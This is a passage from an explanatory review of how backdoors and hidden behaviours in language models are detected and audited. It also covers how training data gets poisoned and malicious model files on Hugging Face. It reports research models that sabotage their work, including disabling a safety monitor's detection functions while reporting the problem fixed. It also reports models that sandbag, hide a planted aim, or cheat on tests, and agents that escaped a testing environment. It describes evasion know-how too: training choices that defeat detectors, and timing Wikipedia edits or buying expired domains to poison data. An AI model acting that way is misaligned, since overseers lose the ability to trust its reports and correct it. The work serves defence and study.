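Someone who has the weights can search for a trigger by calculation instead of trial. Let $t$ be a candidate trigger, $x\oplus t$ a prompt with the candidate added, and $y^*$ the feared output. The search looks for the $t$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[-\ln p(y^*\mid x\oplus t)\right],$$

where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to $y^*$. The gradient of this loss indicates which changes to $t$ would make the feared output more likely, so the search can improve a candidate step by step. This is called trigger inversion.

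In ToxScreen, three versions of this search never recovered the planted trigger. One of them adjusted a five-token ending for up to 300 rounds to make the model start answering harmful requests. The endings that worked were generic jailbreaks, strings that can also get harmful answers out of models with no backdoor. The loss does not favor the attacker's string over any other string with the same effect.

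To tell planted triggers from jailbreaks, the team measured how strongly changes to the input affect the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse. They expected a trigger to weaken this effect by routing the computation around the refusal mechanism, and a jailbreak to leave it mostly intact. Keeping only candidates that cut the measure to 80% or less of its normal value removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. This result is promising but preliminary. The published comparison averages the triggers into one point per model size, and the paper gives the cut-off as 70% in one place and 80% in another.

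Trigger inversion has done better on small classifiers, which have only a few possible outputs to check. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) first ran three detectors on a public benchmark, where the detectors caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models. Two of the detectors use inversion. The third is a meta-classifier, trained on clean and backdoored models to recognise the statistics of tampered weights.

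The team then planted its own backdoors in one small model and varied the intensity of training on the poisoned data. Conservative training used less poisoned data and a lower learning rate, and stopped as soon as the trigger worked. Aggressive training used a higher learning rate and ran for 200 passes through the data. Both made backdoors harder to detect than the usual settings did in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In one case, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

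After aggressive training, the search failed because only the exact trigger worked, so the gradient gave almost no guidance until the search was already close. After conservative training, the gradient pointed the right way, but the trigger's effect was so weak that the detector dismissed it. The meta-classifier failed on aggressively trained models, even though their weights had moved further than usual from a clean model's, because it had learned from examples with typical settings. Training it on a wider range of examples might fix that. Until then, a high score on a benchmark of typical backdoors is weak evidence that a detector will catch an attacker who can download it and adjust the training until the model passes.

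#### Getting the model to reveal its poison

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid searching the whole space of triggers by using the model's memory. Models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored ones reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings.
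2. It looks for fragments that recur in this text.
3. It cuts the fragments into candidate triggers and scores each one.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the answers sharply.

The score for a candidate $x$ is an average over a set of prompts $P$:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right].$$

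The first term measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. In backdoored models this is unusually low for the real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the other text. The second term measures how varied the output is, and the third measures how probable the model's normal answer remains. A real trigger should make all three low. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set their relative weight.

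The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the hostile-sentence payload and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code. The table compares its detection rates on the hostile-sentence models with those of BAIT and ICLScan. ICLScan, which must be given the payload, checks how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

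| Model family | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million weights | 6 | Did not finish | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages fit totals of 7 and 13 models, not 6 and 12, so the comparison may not be exact.

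The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because parts of it often work. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger produced the payload about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger set off the backdoors it studied. However, further clean training stopped Souly's model from responding to similar phrases, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately train a backdoor to respond only to a precise trigger.

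The method also depends on the model having memorised a specific trigger string. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran it on 18 models that insert a name or sentence whenever they perform a certain task, such as writing verse. Fragments of the inserted content appeared in the text extracted from all 18, but the scanner flagged none of them because there was no trigger string to reconstruct. It also missed two of four models that did have a trigger string. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant to fingerprint their own models.

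#### Watching internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it processes an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. At that AUROC, a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting examples that did not include the trigger.

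A probe can only react to an input that somebody supplies. It could flag the trigger when it appears in use, much like the defender in Christiano's game, but it doesn't help a tester find the trigger before release. Recognising a trigger also doesn't mean understanding the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch language after a trigger and broke down their activity into features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning one off did not necessarily stop the language switch.

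A monitor trained to detect something other than backdoors could also fail when a trigger is present. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that adding a trigger to a harmful request makes the model's internal representation of it resemble that of a harmless one. A probe trained to detect harmful requests might then miss it.

### A clean model for comparison

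People who fine-tune or download a model can often get the public base model it came from. Sun and colleagues compare the two models to look for the task-based poisoning that Microsoft's scanner missed. They give both models prompts from 141 tasks and pick the three tasks on which the models' next-token probabilities differ most. They then draw 90 answers per task from each model and look for a string that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

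This method identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 Llama models, and in 45 of the 53 whose attack had succeeded. It also flagged one of 30 clean models. The result for successful attacks is partly true by definition, because the researchers called an attack successful if the inserted content appeared in at least 60% of answers, which is also the threshold for detection. An attack below that threshold might still satisfy the attacker, such as a company paying to have its brand mentioned in 40% of answers.

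An attacker could also rotate between several names for the same thing so that no single string reaches the threshold, and one such attack escaped detection. The method also depends on the tester's list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method declared 100 of the 108 poisoned models clean.

Comparing next-token probabilities put the poisoned task among the top three in 73 models. Comparing internal activity, which requires access to the weights, did so in only 25 or 29, depending on the signal. But when the researchers also had clean models fine-tuned on the same tasks, internal signals put it in the top three every time. At least for this problem, a good comparison model helped more than access to the weights.

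If no closely matched model exists, a tester can try to make one. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a clean public model and train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect's. Few or none of those prompts should set off the backdoor, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing without the hidden part. One of their scores for the remaining mismatch on a prompt $x$ is

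$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\left(1-\cos\left(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right),$$

where $h_l$ is the activity at layer $l$, written as a vector, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

They scored 518 groups of ten prompts and ranked the groups by mismatch. Relevant groups ranked well above chance in all eight backdoored models. In a model triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a series of novels, the group about those novels came first. None of the prompts in that list met the trigger condition, but a person reading the top of it would know which topic to investigate. As with ToxScreen's list of tokens, though, the researchers had included a few groups close to the triggers. They also don't expect the method to locate an arbitrary memorised string, because such a trigger has no related topics.

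Haselhorst and colleagues then simulated an attacker who trains the suspect model to resemble the clean one. They conclude that hiding the backdoor this way ruins it, but in one version the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the telltale group fell from first place to 31st. An attacker might well accept that result, and a tester who read only the top ten groups would miss the telltale one.

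Hughes and colleagues tried a similar disguise and found that its effect on the backdoor depended on the payload. Backdoors that produced a negative tone still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts, excluding the largest models, which the training broke. The success rate of backdoors that suppressed refusals fell from about 39% to 9%. They did not test whether the disguise fooled a detector.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, use a clean model differently. They measure how badly the clean and suspect models each predict the payloads of some invented backdoors, and flag the suspect if its loss is lower by more than a set margin. The idea is that a model with one backdoor takes on another more easily. The test is fast because it doesn't search for the trigger. But any other difference in training could also lower the loss, so the result depends heavily on how closely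 the clean model matches the suspect.

### The training data

A developer who still has the training data can search it for the trigger. *SCOUT* (2025) does this for text classifiers by training a small classifier on a balanced part of the data and measuring how strongly each word pushes the result towards the attacker's suspected target class. A trigger should do so more strongly and consistently than ordinary words, even if it fits its context, as a medical term does in a medical text.

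*SCOUT* flags words whose average influence is above a chosen percentile. Some words will always exceed it, even in clean data, so a flag is a reason to inspect the examples, not evidence of an attack. The method also requires a list of possible classes, which an assistant that writes free text doesn't have. And it can't flag a trigger that never appears in the data, like the film character in Wallace's experiment.

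### Backdoors that researchers plant themselves

In nearly all these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors themselves or downloaded ones that other researchers had planted, so they knew what a success would look like. Sometimes they put the answer, or something close to it, on the list of things to try. Audits avoid this problem when the auditors don't know what is wrong with the model.

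The backdoors are also much alike. Bullwinkel and Haselhorst used models built on the same published recipe, with the same trigger. The main generative models in these tests acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning or similar later training, often with 1% to 10% of the training data poisoned. None of the studies tested its detector on a backdoor that, like Hu's, entered through pretraining data and survived clean post-training. Such a backdoor might be harder to extract from the model's memory, since the model has seen so much other data, but nobody has measured this.

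The false-positive rates are also uncertain, because the studies included few clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 13. On a site with over a million model files, even a 1% rate would mean more than 10,000 false alarms.

Most of the triggers were a word or a short phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) studies backdoors that respond to who is speaking, and cites others that respond to several short strings spread over a conversation. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on what a model can infer about its situation. A list of candidate tokens would not include triggers of that kind.

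## Blind audits by human investigators

In a blind audit, investigators examine a model without knowing what, if anything, somebody planted in it. A red team trains a model to have a specific defect. A blue team of investigators gets the model, a time limit and a set of permitted tools, and reports what it thinks is wrong. The red team or a referee then grades the report. The blue team has to decide where to look, and whether a strange answer is a sign of tampering or something an untampered model might also produce.

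In the audits below, the red teams planted hidden aims, sabotage and deliberate underperformance. The investigators' task was never to find a rare string, but some of the defects did depend on a condition, such as the topic or who was asking, much as a backdoor depends on a trigger.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known game appears in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic invented 52 errors that reward models might make when scoring answers, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. They trained a version of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model on documents that described all 52 errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

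The model then exploited the other five as well. The only thing connecting the 52 behaviours is the belief that reward models like them, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. They also trained it never to admit this aim. The documents served much the same purpose as the declarations in Hu's experiments.

Four teams then investigated. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only query the model, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site that interviewed the researchers. After a period of open investigation, the red team told all four teams about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them for its cause and a list of other bad things the model did for the same reason. Only the three teams with weights and data answered correctly.

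The winners succeeded by finding the few training documents that described the errors. They could then read the full list or ask the model for everything it had learned about the subject. Several kinds of clue led them to these documents. In chats with the model, auditors noticed oddities such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. When asked to rate its own personality, the model gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some auditors started the model's answer with a private note about what to leave out, and the model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

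The best team needed 90 minutes of one researcher's time. The researcher used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that each ideally correspond to one concept. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features it activated. One of them was also strongly active on the documents about reward-model errors.

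The researchers found the documents equally well without the model, by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence, so this was weaker evidence than it first seemed that the autoencoder could extract knowledge the model was hiding. The autoencoder was more useful when the starting point was an odd output, such as an omelette recipe containing chocolate. A search for text similar to the recipe finds only more recipes, but some of the features active while the model writes it relate to reward-model errors. Turning those features on and off showed that they helped cause the chocolate to appear.

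Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. There were only four teams, and they differed in more than their access. The fourth team lacked the weights and the data, so we can't tell from its failure which of the two it needed. The text search suggests that the data might have been enough, but only because the documents described the defect in plain English. A search for text about concerning AI behaviour would probably not find Hu's invented changelogs, and it would not find the lists of numbers that gave a model a preference for owls.

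Queries alone could also yield clues. After the game, the researchers found that the model revealed more when they made it write the user's side of the conversation. In another method, they had it continue a third-person description of a misbehaving assistant. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, report that the first method had revealed information about the reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. At 11.4%, 25 independent samples would give about a 95% chance of at least one clue, though the auditor would still have to recognise it.

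The researchers' own version of the model, built from a Llama model with 70 billion weights, was harder to question. After training it to conceal its aim, they tried each method 100 times, and the methods almost never worked. The result for the user's side of the conversation barely contradicts the earlier one, because a method that works 1.2% of the time would fail 100 times in a row about 30% of the time. The drop from 11.4%, however, is too large to be chance. An automated questioner also failed, even when the researchers told it the secret.

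A ready-made autoencoder did have one feature that was active when this model exploited the errors. Anthropic's autoencoder had been easier to use in one respect, because its training data included the planted documents. The ready-made one was not trained on those documents, and its feature also responded to chemistry terms and other technical text. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues ran no blind audit, so they don't know whether an investigator would have recognized the feature's significance.

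### Five models, one auditor and two hours

Before releasing a model, Anthropic audits it for signs of harmful aims. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of that audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company. They made the training data by instructing a model to sabotage its work and then deleting the instruction, a method similar to the one Das and colleagues used to make their slanted answers.

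The saboteurs deleted files, broke code and gave unhelpful answers, mostly when the work was for Anthropic, so the topic acted roughly as a trigger. On several benchmarks of general skill, the five models did not differ significantly, as expected from the experiments on poisoned training data.

An automated auditing agent put the models through invented scenarios, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. It scored each transcript for various kinds of bad behaviour and wrote a summary report. Samuel Bowman, who does a similar job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to judge the models. He was more than 97% confident that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company and less than 50% confident that either benign model was, so he classified all five correctly. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The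 saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the problem was fixed.

On its own, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when it combined them. A few damning transcripts barely raised a saboteur's average score, and the increase was hard to notice because the benign models also behaved erratically at times. Suppose 10 transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2. The overall average is then 2.04, and a harmless model that is slightly more erratic will look worse. The written summary also left out the damning cases.

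Bowman read the transcripts with the highest scores instead. Scores for bizarre behaviour were particularly useful, because many of the transcripts that ranked high on them contained sabotage. A program can list the highest-scoring transcripts as easily as it can average the scores, but it may be harder to automate the judgement that a strange action was sabotage and not another erratic mistake. The study had only one auditor, so it can't show how far the result depended on his skill or experience. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the agent would have succeeded alone if the benign models had been as well behaved as the ones Anthropic sells.

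This is a clear success for output-only testing. Bowman judged the models by what they wrote and did, including the reasoning they wrote before answering. In some cases the agent prompted an admission by writing the start of the model's answer, but he also found overt sabotage by all three saboteurs.

The audit succeeded because nobody had trained these models to conceal their behaviour. Bowman also knew that he was looking for sabotage, and the scenarios included the kind of work that triggered it. Random guessing would classify all five models correctly one time in 32, so the result isn't strong evidence of the audit's general accuracy. Treutlein and colleagues expect it to be much harder to catch models whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes, or that recognise an audit and behave well until it ends.

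### Models trained to look weak

The UK AI Security Institute set its auditors the harder problem of detecting sandbagging, in which a model hides its true ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Testers could see the poor performance without the password, but couldn't easily tell it from a lack of ability. Three other models performed honestly but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

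The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. Labelling every model honest would have classified three correctly. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so their transcripts contained no obvious sign of pretence. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the team couldn't tell which detections to trust.

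Methods based on outputs had mostly worked in an easier trial game, in which the red team made little effort to fool the auditors. Auditors who relied on outputs did much worse against models trained to defeat those methods, as in the replication of Anthropic's game.

The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the sandbaggers' full performance, which exposed the one the team had missed. But it also improved some of the honest models, and the final score was still only two out of five. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. They also warn that a model locked with a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for some other reason.

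### Repeating the exercise with an automated investigator

Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced them with an agent that can start afresh each time. The researchers built 56 models from the same Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

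In all 13 set-ups, the investigator, a small Claude model, could hold ordinary conversations with its target, and in most it also had one extra tool. It investigated every model 16 times in each set-up and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten correct, which is a generous standard.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
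|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer begun by the auditor, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from the Petri auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's outputs. In each, the helper writes many varied prompts, runs them and gives the results to the investigator. Without the helper, the investigator used the same methods poorly. In two-thirds of the runs where it was able to make the model continue raw text, it never did.

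One of these tools uncovered something very close to a trigger. Some models praised the work of Anthropic researchers whatever its quality but treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this through conversation, and none of the tools for inspecting internal activity helped. When it had the models write users' messages, they wrote as users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated staff of different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Like Microsoft's scanner, this method uses a model's tendency to reproduce its training data.

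White-box tools did help with some of the easier models. When the researchers had planted a behaviour through documents and used the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. An autoencoder helped the investigator notice one model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, but two of the output-based tools raised that to 15. The researchers had also used this model when designing their tools.

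Across all tools, the success rate averaged 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Models of the hardest type had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had gone through the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and white-box tools gave slightly worse results than plain conversation.

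The models' internals did contain useful evidence, but the investigator often failed to use it. In one case, the autoencoder pointed to the format of programming contests, but the investigator asked general coding questions and never found that the model cheated on tests it couldn't pass. In another, it read accurate descriptions of a model that became increasingly enthusiastic, but mistook this for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may need less help. People could also do better with the same clues, but nobody has given human auditors these 56 models and the same tools.

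### The dispute over access

Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds. Black-box access only lets auditors query the model. White-box access also lets them inspect and fine-tune it, while grey-box access allows only part of this. Outside-the-box access covers information beyond the model itself, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

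Casper and colleagues argue that black-box auditors can easily miss a backdoor because they can try so few inputs. A developer who knows the tests can correct the answers without correcting the flaw behind them. Even when black-box auditors find a fault, they learn little about its cause. Auditors with more access can fine-tune the model, which can bring out hidden abilities, and examine its training data, which can help them investigate poisoning. Casper and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by having auditors work on the developer's premises or run their tools through a controlled interface that doesn't let them copy the weights.

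Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least black-box access. Two models can behave differently even if they come from the same data or the same training procedure, so evidence about the data or the procedure is not evidence about the finished model. Testing the model itself avoids this problem, reveals fewer trade secrets and costs less. Auditors can also reuse the tests when the developer changes the model's design.

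These positions are more compatible than the titles suggest, because a necessary minimum can still be insufficient. Cen and Alur accept that outputs can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice. The disagreement is about how much more to ask for. Casper and colleagues want white-box and outside-the-box access whenever an audit needs to be rigorous. Cen and Alur would decide case by case what extra evidence the question requires, and they think auditors often don't need access to the whole training pipeline.

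The audits support Casper and colleagues most strongly on training data and fine-tuning. The winning teams in Anthropic's game found the answer through the training data, and fine-tuning was the most effective method in the sandbagging game. The evidence for inspecting internal activity is weaker. Inspection helped one team find the documents quickly, but a text search could have done the same. The probes in the sandbagging game raised false alarms, and the white-box tools in AuditBench did worse than the best black-box ones. AuditBench's investigator didn't have the training data, so the benchmark doesn't test the kind of access that mattered most in Anthropic's game.

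Cen and Alur's point about evidence holds up well. Hu's poisoned agents varied widely in attack success even when their size, trigger and poison rate were the same, so someone who found the poisoned documents would still have to test the model to learn whether the attack had worked. Anthropic's January audit also supports their view that black-box testing can be quick and cheap. However, their claim that its results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong. A sandbagging model performs differently when someone supplies the password, and an operator may serve a different copy or chat template from the one the auditor tested.

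Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure how far access, data and compute can replace one another in an audit. "Data" here means the number of queries or transcripts an auditor has, not the model's training data. They trained small networks to do three auditing tasks and varied the networks' access, data and size. When the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, more queries and a larger network helped much more than access to the classifier's internal activity. This makes sense because the quantity being estimated is a difference between average outputs.

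In another task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the classifier's response to a different input. Networks that saw only the final yes-or-no prediction detected this no better than chance, however many queries they had. Seeing the classifier's raw score or some of its internal layers helped. This matters for remote audits, where the auditor has to trust that the answers came from the right model and the right input.

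The last task was to detect lies by language models. Detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal activity, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts plus activity from the layer nearest the output. Adding further layers helped little. But detectors with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had learned from and only 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, extra access made them worse. An auditor who doesn't know what form the deception takes may therefore gain less from internal access than one would expect from the average scores. None of the three tasks involved a hidden trigger, so the measured trade-offs may not apply to backdoors.

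### What outside evaluators could see in 2026

Anthropic's auditors worked inside the company, where access is easiest to arrange. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that the more promising methods from its game need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that outside access depended on the developer's discretion and was often limited to queries, with access to training data, source code and internal test results even rarer. This is a serious gap for anyone investigating poisoning, because the outcome of Anthropic's game depended on a few training documents.

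*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access. The lowest lets evaluators query the model and gives them minimal information about it. The middle level gives them grey-box access and substantial information. The highest gives them white-box access and comprehensive information, and might suit models that are much more capable than their predecessors or whose release depends on the evaluation.

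Some evaluators got more than query access that year. In March, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that it had reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. For a pilot study in February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Evaluators who can read that reasoning have a better chance of catching a model like Anthropic's overt saboteurs, which sometimes wrote down their intentions. Reading it would help less with sandbaggers like the Institute's, which were trained to underperform without reasoning about it.

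In November, Goyal and colleagues described a trade-off between having a few evaluators embedded in companies with deep access and having more auditors who are more independent but see much less. They also described how narrow access was after a serious incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers were not allowed to query the main model involved, so for that model they lacked even the access that Cen and Alur consider the minimum.

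## What has been observed on the open web, on model-sharing sites and in incidents

In most experiments and audits so far, researchers gave themselves access to the data or model they tampered with. A real attacker has to get that access and needs a reason to choose poisoning over easier crimes.

### Buying and editing training data

Much of the early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get bad examples into a training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether someone with little money and no inside knowledge could do this, and found two ways.

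One way to poison a dataset of captioned images is to buy expired domains that it still links to. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six expired domains for each and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned, though their own server returned only error messages. They then simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in a private copy of LAION-400M and training an image model on it. The attack, which was meant to cause a targeted error rather than install a backdoor, made the model misclassify the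 chosen image in 60% of cases, even though the team couldn't change any captions.

The other way is to edit a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into one of the site's periodic snapshots. Developers train on these snapshots, and a bad edit stays in a snapshot even if volunteers revert it within minutes, as they often do. English Wikipedia's snapshot process copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

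They made no edits, and they expect bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures. But 6.5% would be several hundred thousand articles, and Souly's gibberish backdoor required only 250 documents.

After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six image datasets published a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Downloaders can then discard any image whose hash doesn't match. The researchers also added an option to check the hashes to the most popular download tool, but three datasets released after the first version of the paper came without hashes.

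A strict hash check also discards images that have been changed harmlessly, such as by resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the mismatches were probably harmless. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot while trusted moderators correct it. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the researchers don't report that it adopted either remedy.

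They also looked for signs that somebody had already bought domains to poison a dataset. In one dataset, they found only one domain that had changed both owner and images, and its new owner was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, about three-quarters of the domains hosted at least one altered image. They checked a few thousand of these domains and found nothing malicious. They compared images and ownership records but did not test models, and their search would have missed an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain.

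### Malicious code in model files

Reports about malicious models often use "backdoor" to mean a way into somebody's computer. A backdoor in a model's weights can affect only what the model outputs, whereas code that comes with a model can take over the machine regardless of those outputs.

One common way to deliver such code is pickle, a Python format that many machine-learning tools use to save models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and its author can include instructions that run any program. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) sorts 15 model formats by this risk. Pickle and four similar formats can run arbitrary code when loaded, and TensorFlow and Keras formats can in some circumstances. Safetensors, which holds only numbers, has no known way to run code on loading, and GGUF had no known way when the paper was written.

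A safe format for the weights doesn't protect users who also run a script from the same repository, and many legitimate models need such a script. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes custom loading code as normal practice on Hugging Face and reports a surge in the month DeepSeek released its R1 model, when 3,405 new repositories contained it. Users who routinely approve such code are presumably less likely to notice a malicious script.

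Output tests do not protect against an attack that runs when a model is loaded. Loading the model to test it may let the attacker steal the tester's passwords before the model has answered any questions, and the model may then answer all of them correctly.

Several teams have searched model-sharing sites for malicious files. Zhao's team scanned a copy of Hugging Face for three months at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) covers files from repositories last updated in 2025. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) loaded and ran models from three sites, including Hugging Face, and recorded the requests each one made to the operating system. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned every public model repository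 on Hugging Face.

| Study | What it covered | Malicious items found | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets | 91 models and 9 dataset scripts | Analysing the code |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* | 77,974 model files | 23 | Running the models, then manual checks |
| Ali and Case | 145,000 models from March to May 2026 | 41 | Running the models and recording system activity |
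| Düzgün | 3.27 million repositories | 5 | Examining GGUF files without running them |

In the first three studies, between about one in 8,000 and one in 3,400 models was malicious. Düzgün's rate is far lower, at least partly because all five malicious files were GGUF files that misused a template or had a program hidden at the end. None of these studies looked for triggers in weights, so the millions of models they cleared could still have backdoors there.

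A malicious file isn't always part of a real attack. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 they found as real-world malware, which suggests that many of the others were tests or demonstrations. One of the two gave an outsider remote control of the user's computer. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads when they found it. The other collected information about the user's computer and sent it out.

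Four existing scanners caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 models. This comparison favors Ali and Case's own tool, because the 41 are the models it found, and nobody knows how many it missed. Like output testing, their tool can miss harmful code that waits for a particular input, because it gives each model an artificial input and detects harmful code only if that code runs.

Public warnings don't stop people from using risky models. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as vulnerable, though not necessarily malicious, and found 3,757 of them named in public code. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads, was on the list because its pickle format allows code to run.

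Nguyen and colleagues looked for common patterns in Python files that used these models, and found none that checked where the model came from. This method could have missed unusual checks, or checks that a company runs before its programmers get the model.

### Attacks on Hugging Face users in 2026

The most prominent case of 2026 came to light on 7 May. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), somebody had copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter release almost word for word. The copy included a script and instructions to run it. On Windows, the script showed fake training output to look like ordinary loading code while it fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

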